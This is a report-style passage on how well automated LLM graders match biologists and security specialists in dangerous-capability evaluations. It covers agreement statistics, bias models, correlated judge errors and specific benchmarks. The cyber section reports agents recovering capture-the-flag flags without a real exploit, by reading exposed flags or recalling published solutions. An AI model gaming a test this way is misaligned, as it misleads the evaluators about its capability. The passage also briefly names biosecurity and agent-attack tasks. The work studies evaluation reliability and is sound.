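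*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives the first grader 88% and the one that flags nothing 50%. This is a better way to choose between graders, but it still doesn't show how many false alarms a grader raises. If only 10 of 10,000 answers were dangerous, the first grader would still score 88%, but it would raise about 400 false alarms while finding eight of the dangerous answers.

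*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa, so that readers can tell real disagreement from the effect of lopsided labels. Publishing the four counts in the first table would be better still, because readers could then calculate every measure themselves. Raw agreement alone can make a grader look much better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement on one widely used benchmark.

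### Experts as the yardstick

Zhang and Coston required a kappa of at least 0.8 before they accepted their judge for the first group of models. A fixed threshold like this doesn't account for how well two experts would agree on the same task. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 law and finance tasks with rubrics by qualified professionals, measured that agreement. For 101 tasks, two experts and three language models marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54.

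Neither the three models nor the experts would pass a test that required a kappa of 0.8. An expert's own mistakes limit how well anyone can match that expert. Suppose that half the criteria are truly met and that the two experts make mistakes independently. A kappa of 0.59 would then mean that each is right about 88% of the time, and a grader that was always right would reach only about 0.77 against either of them. Agreement between experts is therefore the fair standard for a grader that will do the same job. Evaluators have to measure it on the same answers, with experts who have not seen each other's scores. *PRBench* also reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the rubric criteria were valid, not on whether an answer met them.

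A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may still make mistakes that neither expert makes. Suppose that two experts judge 100 answers, agree on 80 and split on 20. One grader agrees with both experts on all 80 and sides with each expert on ten of the other 20, so it agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A second grader does the same on the 20 disputed answers but contradicts both experts on ten of the 80 they agreed on. It agrees with each expert 80% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, so an evaluator could report that it had reached expert level despite those ten mistakes. To catch this, evaluators should report the grader's results separately for the answers on which the experts agreed.

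Experts can also agree and be wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* objects to kappa partly because kappa measures consistency between two sources of labels, whereas the evaluator wants to know which answers are correct. That objection is decisive when the correct answers are known, but in biosecurity they usually aren't, because nobody will carry out a dangerous procedure to test the instructions. Virologists' low scores in their own sub-areas are a reason to doubt a verdict even when two of them agree on it.

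An average may also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three model judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. Kappa averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across seven criteria and three judges. A grader with an acceptable average may therefore still be unreliable on the criterion that covers the most dangerous answers.

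### Separating leniency, favouritism and length

Measures of agreement show how much a grader and an expert differ but not why. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has developed a statistical framework for finding the causes. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a Bayesian regression, which estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers the scores. In simplified form:

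φ = overall average + grader + target model + (grader with target model) + length effect × length of answer

The quantity φ is a hidden continuous measure of how highly a grader rates an answer. Estimated cut-off points divide it into the marks on the rubric, such as 1 to 10. The cut-offs needn't be evenly spaced, so the model doesn't assume that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 9 to 10. The analysis is Bayesian, meaning it starts with loose assumptions about the size of each effect and uses the data to produce a range of plausible values. That range is especially useful when an expert has graded only about a hundred answers.

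Each term isolates a different explanation:

- The grader term measures leniency, meaning how much higher or lower a grader scores than the others on the same answers.
- The term for a grader paired with a target model measures favouritism, meaning any extra credit beyond the grader's general leniency and the target's general quality.
- The length effect measures how much a grader's verdict changes as an answer gets longer. It can differ between graders, so evaluators can compare the grader's taste for long answers with the expert's.

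Suppose experts give models A and B an average of 5 points each, while a grader from the same family as A gives A 7 points and B 6. The grader is lenient by 1.5 points on average and gives A one point more than B, a difference the experts' scores don't show. Now suppose A's answers are 200 words longer on average and the grader adds half a point for every 100 words. Length then explains the whole extra point, and none of it is favouritism. The regression can separate length from favouritism only if each model's answers vary in length. It couldn't if A always wrote 600 words and B always wrote 400.

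The framework can also show how much of a disagreement is correctable. In one example, Dubois and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders, and got a value below zero. When they removed each grader's general leniency and recalculated it, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from steady differences in severity rather than erratic judgment.

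All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how large these biases are in practice. If a grader gives one model more credit than the experts do, the regression also can't show whether the grader favours that model or recognised something the experts missed. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short account of the framework, advises evaluators to check a grader on the specific task they intend to use it for.

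Published estimates of bias support that advice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for a very small model to about 0.13 for a much stronger one. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers among their 21 judges, at least with the one rubric they used. They also found that two judges already in commercial use gave very consistent verdicts when asked again, but that the order in which two answers appeared noticeably affected those verdicts.

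The framework includes a formal test of whether a grader is close enough to an expert. Evaluators choose a range of differences they consider too small to matter, called a region of practical equivalence. If all plausible values for the grader effect fall inside this region, they treat the grader and the expert as equivalent. *Skewed Score* mentions a common default, which allows a shift that would raise a 50% chance of reaching a given mark to about 54%.

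That default is a statistical convention, and someone has to decide whether it suits the danger being evaluated. It also applies to the average difference, so a grader that scored half the answers three points too high and the rest three points too low could pass. Evaluators therefore need to check errors on individual answers too. The tolerance should depend on how they will use the scores. Constant leniency does little harm when they compare two versions of a model, but it can push a model's score over a fixed threshold. When the grader screens answers before expert review, missing a dangerous answer is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

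### Mistakes that models share

Comparing one grader with another can't reveal a mistake that both make. Language models, including the target model and its graders, learn from much the same text, often by similar methods. If a common error appears in many descriptions of a laboratory technique, the target may repeat it and the grader may accept it. The evaluation then overstates the danger, because it gives credit for instructions that would fail. A strong target may also include a correct but little-known step that the grader marks as wrong. This is more worrying, because the evaluation then understates the danger.

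Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel of graders. He gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their majority view as correct. He then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × c]

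Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. On two of the three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote, and on the third the two were about equally accurate. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right.

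Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable disagreement, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. On a set of safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the three judges averaged 71% individually.

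In the earlier example, three graders each flag 80% of dangerous answers. If their votes were independent, all three would miss one dangerous answer in 125. With a correlation of 0.56, they would all miss about one in ten, according to a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial).

Choosing graders from different companies does not make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from Google alone. The correlation between leading models and smaller open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes on the general benchmark, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of the three strongest judges was still more accurate on that benchmark than the mixed panel.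 The mixed panel did best on the safety comparisons, but its accuracy was only 71%.

These experiments measured errors that graders share with one another. The evidence on errors that a grader shares with the model it grades is less direct. Kohli cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. If leading models share mistakes across companies, using one company's model to grade another's is a weak safeguard. An expert's training is different enough to expose some of the mistakes that models share.

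### Validation on older models

Evaluators usually validate a grader on existing answers and then use it on a newer model. The earlier result may not hold for the newer model, because a weak model's dangerous answers tend to be easier to judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a judge's error rates to vary between different kinds of output. A small change to the 1,000-answer example shows why this variation matters.

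Suppose that 40 of the 50 dangerous answers are blatant and ten are subtle, and that the grader flags 36 of the blatant ones and four of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 80%, as before. A stronger target model then produces ten blatant answers and 40 subtle ones. If the grader still flags 90% of the blatant answers and 40% of the subtle ones, it catches nine blatant and 16 subtle answers, or 25 of the 50. Its sensitivity has fallen to 50% even though the grader hasn't changed. The evaluators would not notice the fall unless experts examined the new answers.

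Zhang and Coston validated their judge on models tested in August 2026, and again when they added newer models in September. On whether a response acknowledged a particular statistical problem, kappa fell from between 0.81 and 0.89 to 0.53. They attribute the drop to lopsided labels, since the newer models nearly always acknowledged the problem. That is plausible, because raw agreement fell only from 93% to 90%.

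Lopsided labels are a less convincing explanation for the results on another of their measures, whether a response claimed to have predicted the right quantity. Raw agreement on this measure fell from 96% on the earlier models to 88% on the main sample of newer ones, and to 76% on 21 responses from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same judge agreed with the researcher almost perfectly throughout on whether the program used a correct method. The samples differed in other ways and the last is small, so the drop doesn't prove that newer models are harder to judge, but the results suggest that a grader can become less reliable within weeks on one criterion while staying reliable on another.

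A more capable grader might keep up, but researchers disagree about how far skill at answering questions carries over to judging answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between the two abilities and another that argued they need not go together. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's performance on a task may affect how validly it can judge that task. Rubrics and reference answers reduce the knowledge a grader needs, but an expert can't write a rubric item for a method nobody expected.

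The difficulty is greatest when the target is the most capable model available, because no grader can be more capable than it. Evaluators can use a sample of expert labels to correct a grader's overall results. But according to a mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues, summarised by Kohli, no such correction can reduce the number of labels they need by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the target.

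## How well do automated graders match biologists?

On average, automated graders can come close to biologists' marks if biologists have written a detailed rubric. But the closest matches are on weak answers and simple tasks. When experts rechecked a small sample of instructions that a grader had judged workable, they marked most of them down.

### The claim of parity

In June 2025, Persaud and colleagues reported that their automated grader had reached parity with human experts. They were testing whether models could explain common laboratory techniques that someone might use to make stand-ins for biological threats. For each of 48 questions, the rubric listed between one and 22 points that a good answer should contain, and each point earned one mark or none. Three biologists with doctorates marked answers written by Mistral-7B, a small open model.

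RAND's summary of the study doesn't specify which measure of agreement "parity" refers to. The term could mean only that the grader's and the experts' average scores were similar, or that the grader agreed with each expert as often as the experts agreed with one another, which would be a much stronger result. Persaud and colleagues call their investigation preliminary and want a more rigorous study before anyone draws firm conclusions.

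The grader also scored 11 models, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest. Scores rose with the models' general reasoning ability, but this is weak support for the grader, because one that rewarded only fluent, well-organised writing would probably have produced a similar ranking.

### One rubric against more elaborate designs

In an April 2026 study, Dev and colleagues reused the same 48 answers and published the grader's errors. They also used 70 runs, ten from each of seven models, in which AI agents tried to order a DNA sequence through the programming interface of Twist Bioscience, a commercial supplier. A biologist with a doctorate scored each run from 0 to 6 for how far the agent got.

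They tried four of their five grader designs on these biology tests:

- one rubric, marked in a single call;
- a list of items, marked in separate calls;
- a rewritten rubric, where a model first expands the criteria with an expert persona, decision rules and examples;
- an optimised prompt, where software tries different wordings and keeps the one with the lowest error on practice answers.

The fifth design breaks a rubric into a tree of weighted criteria. The researchers used it only on school essays and on responses to harmful requests.

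The table gives the normalised mean absolute error, where lower is better. The figure before each slash is for the 48 written answers and the figure after it is for the 70 agent runs.

| Grader | One rubric | List of items | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 / 0.038 | 0.144 / 0.086 | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.122 / 0.188 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 / 0.045 | 0.146 / 0.076 | 0.149 / 0.141 | 0.283 / 0.188 |
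| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 / 0.041 | 0.136 / 0.086 | 0.192 / 0.045 | 0.213 / 0.188 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 / 0.105 | 0.148 / 0.131 | 0.184 / 0.214 | 0.204 / 0.198 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 / 0.060 | 0.155 / 0.081 | 0.258 / 0.052 | 0.251 / 0.188 |

GPT-4.1 with one rubric had the lowest error on both tests. On the written answers, it was off by an average of 12% of the available marks, or 1.2 marks on a ten-mark question. On the agent runs, its error of 0.038 comes to 16 points across all 70 runs, which could mean it was off by one point on 16 runs and made no error on the other 54.

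Stronger models explain the cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points that Dev and colleagues, in their summary, credit to using a single rubric. The baseline graders also used a single rubric, but ran on weaker models: GPT-4.1 nano for the agent runs, and an older open model called Prometheus for the responses to harmful requests. The figure therefore doesn't compare a single rubric with the elaborate designs, and it doesn't show how to design a grader.

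The table is the right evidence on design, and it supports a more limited conclusion. On the agent runs, a single rubric worked best for four of the five models, often by a wide margin. On the written answers, GPT-4.1 did almost equally well with a single rubric, a rewritten rubric or an optimised prompt, and the differences are well within the margin of error. The three smaller models did better when the rubric was split into a list of items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, perhaps because a small model struggles to apply up to 22 points at once. An evaluator with a strong model gains nothing from a more elaborate design, but one who has to use a small model probably should split up the rubric.

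The optimised prompt failed on the agent runs. Four models had exactly the same error, 0.188, which suggests that the prompt made them all give the same marks, possibly a single mark for every run. The researchers attribute the failure to the practice answers used to tune the prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer at a chosen quality, and the answer entered the set only if another model, o4-mini, agreed with the intended score. Two models can easily agree on examples that look nothing like real agent runs. The same problem is likely when evaluators tune a grader on synthetic answers to save on expert marking.

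### The comparison with non-experts

Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. Each marked all 48 answers with the same rubric, and their average error was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1. In a simple regression, GPT-4.1 had a statistically significant advantage of 5.3 percentage points. When the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders, the advantage fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

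The non-expert error drops from 0.187 to 0.137 when the regression has a separate term for each grader, probably because one of the three research assistants was much better than the others. That version needs one grader as a reference point, so 0.137 may be the error of a single assistant. If so, the other two averaged about 0.21, and GPT-4.1 would have roughly matched the best of the three and clearly beaten the rest. Three people are too few to show which of them is typical. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a difference of 8 points or more with their sample.

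It's also unclear what help the three research assistants had. Dev and colleagues write in one chapter that the instructions discouraged outside resources such as web searches, but in an appendix that they neither encouraged nor discouraged using the internet or AI tools. If any of the assistants consulted a chatbot, part of the comparison was between two language models instead of between a model and a person.

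A more serious gap is that the researchers used the average of three biologists' marks as the correct answer but don't report how far each biologist was from the other two. The grader's error of 0.120 might therefore be about the same as an expert's or twice as large. Some of the error is also unavoidable for a grader that can only give 0 or 1. If two biologists think an answer contains a required point and the third doesn't, the "correct" mark for that point is 0.67, and the grader will be off by at least 0.33. That error is large on a question with one point in its rubric but has little effect on a question with 22.

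Because these results don't include the experts' own errors, they can't confirm the earlier claim that automated graders match experts. They do support the weaker claim that a good model with an expert's rubric can replace the untrained people some evaluators hire to mark answers.

A research assistant took about four hours to mark the 48 answers, which cost $240 at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost about 16 cents, making it 900 times faster and 1,500 times cheaper. It would still have been 400 times cheaper than a person paid the usual wage on crowd-work websites. These ratios leave out the biologists who wrote the rubric and supplied the reference marks. If three experts each spent four hours on the answers at $150 to $250 an hour, the reference marks alone would cost $1,800 to $3,000. In that case, almost all the cost of a trustworthy grader would come from the expert work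 needed to build and check it.

### Weak answers and old graders

Mistral-7B was already a weak model when Persaud and colleagues published their study. Weak answers tend to leave out many of the required points, and it is easier to see that a point is missing than to judge whether a detailed passage satisfies it. The researchers could have tested for this by reporting the error of a grader that gives every answer the same low mark. If that error were also small, the error of 0.120 would be due more to the poor answers than to GPT-4.1's knowledge of biology.

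Evaluators now have to mark much better answers. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer useful for evaluating new models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Graders most need checking on those tasks, and checking them on a small model's answers to 48 older questions is a poor substitute.

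Only one biologist marked each agent run, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed, and any mistake by the biologist counts as a mistake by the grader. The task also required little biological judgement, since the grader had to read a long log and establish how far the agent had got with an order. The very low error of 0.038 is good evidence that a model can do this, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a sound laboratory protocol from a flawed one.

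The graders are also old models, from 2024 and 2025. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they were slower, more expensive and harder to get consistent results from. Newer models know more biology and would probably grade the same 48 answers better, though not necessarily answers written by newer models.

### When a grader calls a protocol workable

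The UK's AI Security Institute checked its grader on higher-quality answers, and the results were worse. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a method in which a model writes full instructions for a laboratory project and a grader scores them from 0 to 10. Each level of the rubric includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A score of 5 or more means the instructions are "feasible", with no fundamental component missing. The grader marks every set of instructions ten times, and the institute takes the median.

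The published example is a harmless task, which is to genetically engineer a petunia to resist a pesticide without letting the change spread through pollen. The grader rated 86% of the instructions from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then graded a small sample of the instructions rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that sample.

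The standard procedure selected five feasible answers per task at random, so "more than 70%" may rest on very few cases. Pencharz and colleagues also don't say how many of the downgraded answers fell below 5. If all of them did, and the sample was representative, at most about 26% of o1-preview's instructions were feasible, while an evaluator who relied on the grader would have reported 86%.

The grader and the experts often disagreed over the rubric's requirement that the instructions name the specific carrier used to insert the new gene. The grader often accepted a generic carrier. The experts marked those answers down because they had been told to follow the rubric closely and not use their own discretion. Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether naming the specific carrier affects the chance of success, which only a laboratory test could settle. If it doesn't, the grader misapplied the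 rubric but may have been right that the instructions would work on the petunia.

These results are compatible with RAND's low average errors. RAND averaged over all the answers, most of which were probably poor, while the AI Security Institute looked only at answers that had passed. Leniency towards a few good-looking answers barely changes the average error, even though those answers decide the result of a biosecurity evaluation.

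In the institute's check, experts reviewed only answers that the grader had passed, so they couldn't find workable instructions that it had failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that their grader gives a low score to an answer that uses a valid method missing from the rubric, and listing every valid method takes experts a long time. The grader also sometimes credited answers with information they didn't contain, and it couldn't check facts. Its scores came to correlate strongly with those of experts, but only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and the grading prompt, and little of that work carried over to the next task.

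### Evidence from other expert fields

Research on dietitians, psychologists and lawyers points to similar weaknesses, although the tests were small. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. The experts agreed with others in their own field 75% and 72% of the time, respectively. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so GPT-4 was much nearer to chance than the experts were.

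Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both its figures by four percentage points. That is one question out of 25, so it is hardly evidence that a persona helps. On a handful of questions, the same instruction cut GPT-4's agreement with psychologists about which answer was clearer from 70% to 40%. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is also uncertain with only 25 questions.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts spotted, and it tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. A biology grader with the same weaknesses would reward a long protocol and miss an error that would make it fail. However, GPT-4 had no rubric of correct answers, so the findings are relevant to graders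 that rely on their own knowledge, but much less so to graders that only check answers against an expert's list.

A legal exam gives some idea of how persuasive a poor answer can be. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models did worst at writing a judgment, but GPT-4.1's drafts sometimes looked professional enough to convince a non-expert. Another language model's marks differed substantially from the examining committee's.

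### Tasks that a program can check

Evaluators can avoid these problems by choosing tasks that need no judge. *ABC-Bench*, from SecureBio and the research group Active Site, has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. A program tests whether the design or code meets fixed conditions.

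The researchers also recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who spent 175 hours on the tasks. They averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks. Every model tested beat the median expert on all three, and two models got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs.

Limited time, low pay and programming mistakes may help explain the experts' low scores. They had at most five hours for each task and averaged about five hours per submission (175 hours in total), so most of them probably ran out of time. They earned $200 a task, or roughly $40 an hour, which is less than RAND's $60 for research assistants without biology training. Some of their mistakes were in programming, although the researchers corrected simple slips before scoring. The results show that the models are better than these experts at turning biology into working code under a time limit,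 but not that the models are better biologists.

*BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) uses fixed checks to grade how agents interpret experimental data. Eight specialists built 111 tasks from published datasets on viruses, bacteria and toxins. In each task, an agent must work out a property such as how well a virus spreads or whether a bacterium resists a drug. The grading program accepts numbers within a set tolerance, lists that overlap enough with the correct one, and exact matches for categories. If a task has several parts, all of them must be right.

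Over 7,326 runs, the best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, gave the right answer in 50.3% of the attempts it didn't refuse. When the researchers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 came first with 44.1%. Having a program mark every answer, as this study did, removes disagreement about whether an answer is correct, but evaluators still have to decide what to count, and here the treatment of refusals determined which model ranked first.

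### What a checkable task leaves out

Requiring a fixed answer or fixed conditions excludes much of what an attacker might want from a model, such as advice on which method to use or an explanation of why an experiment failed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover open-ended judgments.

One task, about a COVID-19 variant, turned a kind of judgment into a checkable answer. Three measurements suggested that the variant would escape an antibody treatment, and another suggested that it wouldn't. The correct response was to postpone the decision until a further experiment settled the question. Almost every agent rejected the treatment. Opus 5 often named the missing experiment but rejected the treatment anyway, and it scored zero in all eight graded attempts. An expert reading those attempts would see that the model had identified the problem but drawn the wrong conclusion,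 whereas the program gave it the same zero as an agent that had missed the problem entirely.

That lost information could matter in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, because a user with some training might ignore the model's conclusion but use its description of the missing experiment. A failing score would then understate how much the model could help.

Checkable tasks also tend to cover topics with good data. Of the 56 tasks on viruses in *BioSecBench-Function*, 37 concern coronaviruses or influenza A, and 87 of all 111 tasks rely on one type of data, measurements from biophysical assays. Wang and colleagues explain that the coverage follows what researchers have published, which an attacker's choices may not. The team also picked tasks on which agents had tended to fail, so a pass rate of 50% doesn't mean the model can do half of the work in this area.

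### From a good score to a working experiment

Instructions can be marked correct and still not lead to a successful experiment. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

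These percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people with a model and five among 76 without, a difference of one person. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that access to a model nearly doubled the success rate. It does rule out that these models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, although leading models at the time outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

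Hong and colleagues discuss answers that are plausible but wrong. An expert may notice such an answer before acting on it, but a novice may waste days on it. An automated grader might also mark it correct, but the trial did not test graders. To show that graders caused the gap between scores and results, someone would have to grade the answers that participants received and compare those grades with the participants' lab results.

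Another explanation for the gap is that novices lack manual skill and experience with equipment, which no written answer can supply. Pencharz and colleagues also point out that laboratory work always involves trial and error, while their test ends once the model has written its instructions. They suspect that the ability to diagnose failed experiments is a major bottleneck, and they leave open whether their scores predict how much a model helps in a laboratory.

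The laboratory check in *ABC-Bench* removed most of the need for manual skill. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code for a real robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. A person sent the model photographs of the equipment, told it where the materials were and passed on any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing.

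The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. The researchers think this is because the model didn't always test its code in the simulator, whereas the person at the robot kept sending errors back until it fixed them. In this case the automatic score understated what the model could do with a little help. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, however, and the experiment used a standard commercial kit for a routine procedure.

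The two laboratory results are consistent if the main obstacle for novices is physical work. That obstacle is smaller for someone who can use a robot or pay trained staff to follow instructions, so a score for the quality of the instructions should predict their success better. Nobody in the trial had that kind of help. An evaluator could test the idea on harmless procedures by having experienced technicians follow instructions that a grader had scored high and low, then comparing how often each group worked.

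## How well do automated graders match security specialists?

Evaluators in computer security often don't need a grader, because a program can confirm that an attack worked. When they do need one, automated graders have come close to human reviewers in the few published comparisons, but these used few specialists and narrowly defined questions. Faulty tests and disputed rules about what counts as success have caused larger errors than the graders have.

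### What a captured secret proves

Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the target model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret string (the flag). Other tests run the model's exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) on a copy of the vulnerable software to see whether it works. A security team can also let an agent attack an isolated copy of a network and reset it afterwards, whereas nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon by carrying them out.

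An agent that fails at the last step usually scores zero. Only four of the 19 benchmarks in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) give partial credit. One of them, AutoPenBench, uses a language model to decide which milestones an agent has reached. On that benchmark, an agent working alone succeeded in 21% of cases, while a version with human help succeeded in 64%. Some attempts that scored zero therefore probably included work that a person could have completed, and a real attacker could give the same help.

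A flag also doesn't show how serious the break-in would be elsewhere. The same flaw might expose a test page at one company and payment records at another, so someone has to judge severity from what the system is used for. Stealth is easier to measure because a program can count the alerts an attack sets off, but it still takes judgment to say whether a busy security team would notice them in time.

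Success on a test may not carry over to unfamiliar systems either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) cites a study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of an established set of challenges but only 6.3% of challenges in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, but web search also raised one agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

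### Flags without a break-in

Milner and colleagues checked how agents obtained flags in 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. Two graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the log of each run and looked for a genuine exploit before the flag first appeared. They found one for 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. In the other cases, the agent might have read a flag that was left exposed, remembered a published solution or guessed.

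When the researchers gave credit only for demonstrated exploits, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. The correlation between the old and new model rankings was only 0.60.

Cheating explains only part of the fall, because the stricter score also gives no credit for flags that an agent deduced. People reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in an agent's reasoning and concluded that the agent had deduced 115 of them and remembered nine. Those 115 are 11% of all recovered flags. An evaluator has to decide whether deducing the answer to a puzzle shows the skill the test is meant to measure.

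A simple program can't make these distinctions. The researchers tried a keyword search on the command that produced each flag, and it marked 28.2% of the genuine exploits and 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious. The same command may be careful analysis in one run and a way to read an exposed answer in another, so the grader has to follow the whole sequence of events.

To check the graders, security researchers judged 92 cases without seeing the graders' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no exploit had been shown. If every case received one of those two verdicts, the percentages fit a sample with either 15 suspected shortcuts, two of them disputed by the researchers, or 30, with four disputed. If there were only 15, the true rate of agreement on them could be as low as 62%. The graders are good enough to show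 that shortcuts are common, but an evaluator who wants to reject a particular result should have a specialist read the log.

### Three graders and one security expert

Defensive work produces a written report, so there is no flag to check. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies of ten computers they had broken into for the test. Each model had to reconstruct the attack and propose a cleanup plan. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each specifying the evidence a good report should contain. A report can earn up to 3 points per checkpoint for detection, which covers finding the problem, supporting the finding and tracing its cause. It can earn another 2 for a correct and complete plan.

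Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored every report, and the researchers averaged the three scores. One security expert then graded 60 checkpoints, with ten runs for each, without seeing the models' scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96, a weighted kappa of 0.94 and an average gap of 0.15 points. This is the closest match with a specialist among the recent cyber benchmarks.

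The weighted kappa is high partly because it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point disagreement on the detection scale counts only a ninth as much as a three-point one. If every disagreement were one point, an average gap of 0.15 would mean that 15% of the scores were wrong. Errors at that rate hardly matter for ranking 23 models, but they could matter for a threshold that depends on a few critical checkpoints.

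An evaluator who uses a single grader shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.96 with experts, because that comparison used the average of three graders' scores, which removes some of the random error. Any two of the three graders gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.86 or 0.87. The expert comparison may also have averaged the ten runs for each checkpoint, which would have removed more error, but the paper doesn't specify this.

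Because only one expert scored the answers, we can't tell whether a second would have given the same scores, so 0.94 can't be compared with agreement between experts. The detailed checklist also limits what the result shows, because the experts had already done the difficult part by deciding which traces mattered, and the graders mostly had to find them in a report. Wang and colleagues don't report agreement separately for checkpoints that call for more judgment, such as whether a report is honest or how an attack affects a business. The graders also scored the plans without testing them, so a plan with full marks might still fail on the real machine.

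The graders were slightly stricter than the expert, which the researchers find reassuring because stricter graders are less likely to overstate a model's ability. Understating ability is the safer mistake when testing a defensive skill, but in a test of attacking skill it would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

### Simpler questions about logs

*SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that operate a computer, used its grader only to judge whether an attack had succeeded. People who hadn't seen the grader's verdicts checked 100 runs and agreed with it on 96 (kappa 0.911). In all four disagreements, the grader had counted an attack as successful and the people had not.

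The researchers tested for a consistent bias and found no evidence of one (p = 0.125), but the test could not have detected one with only four disagreements. Even when all four point the same way, the lowest p-value it can give is 0.125. The published figures imply that people confirmed either about 32 or about 64 successful attacks, so the grader overstated the number by about 13% or 6%. The paper is good evidence that a grader can read a log as accurately as a person, but weaker evidence that it can replace an expert, because the paper doesn't describe the reviewers as security specialists.

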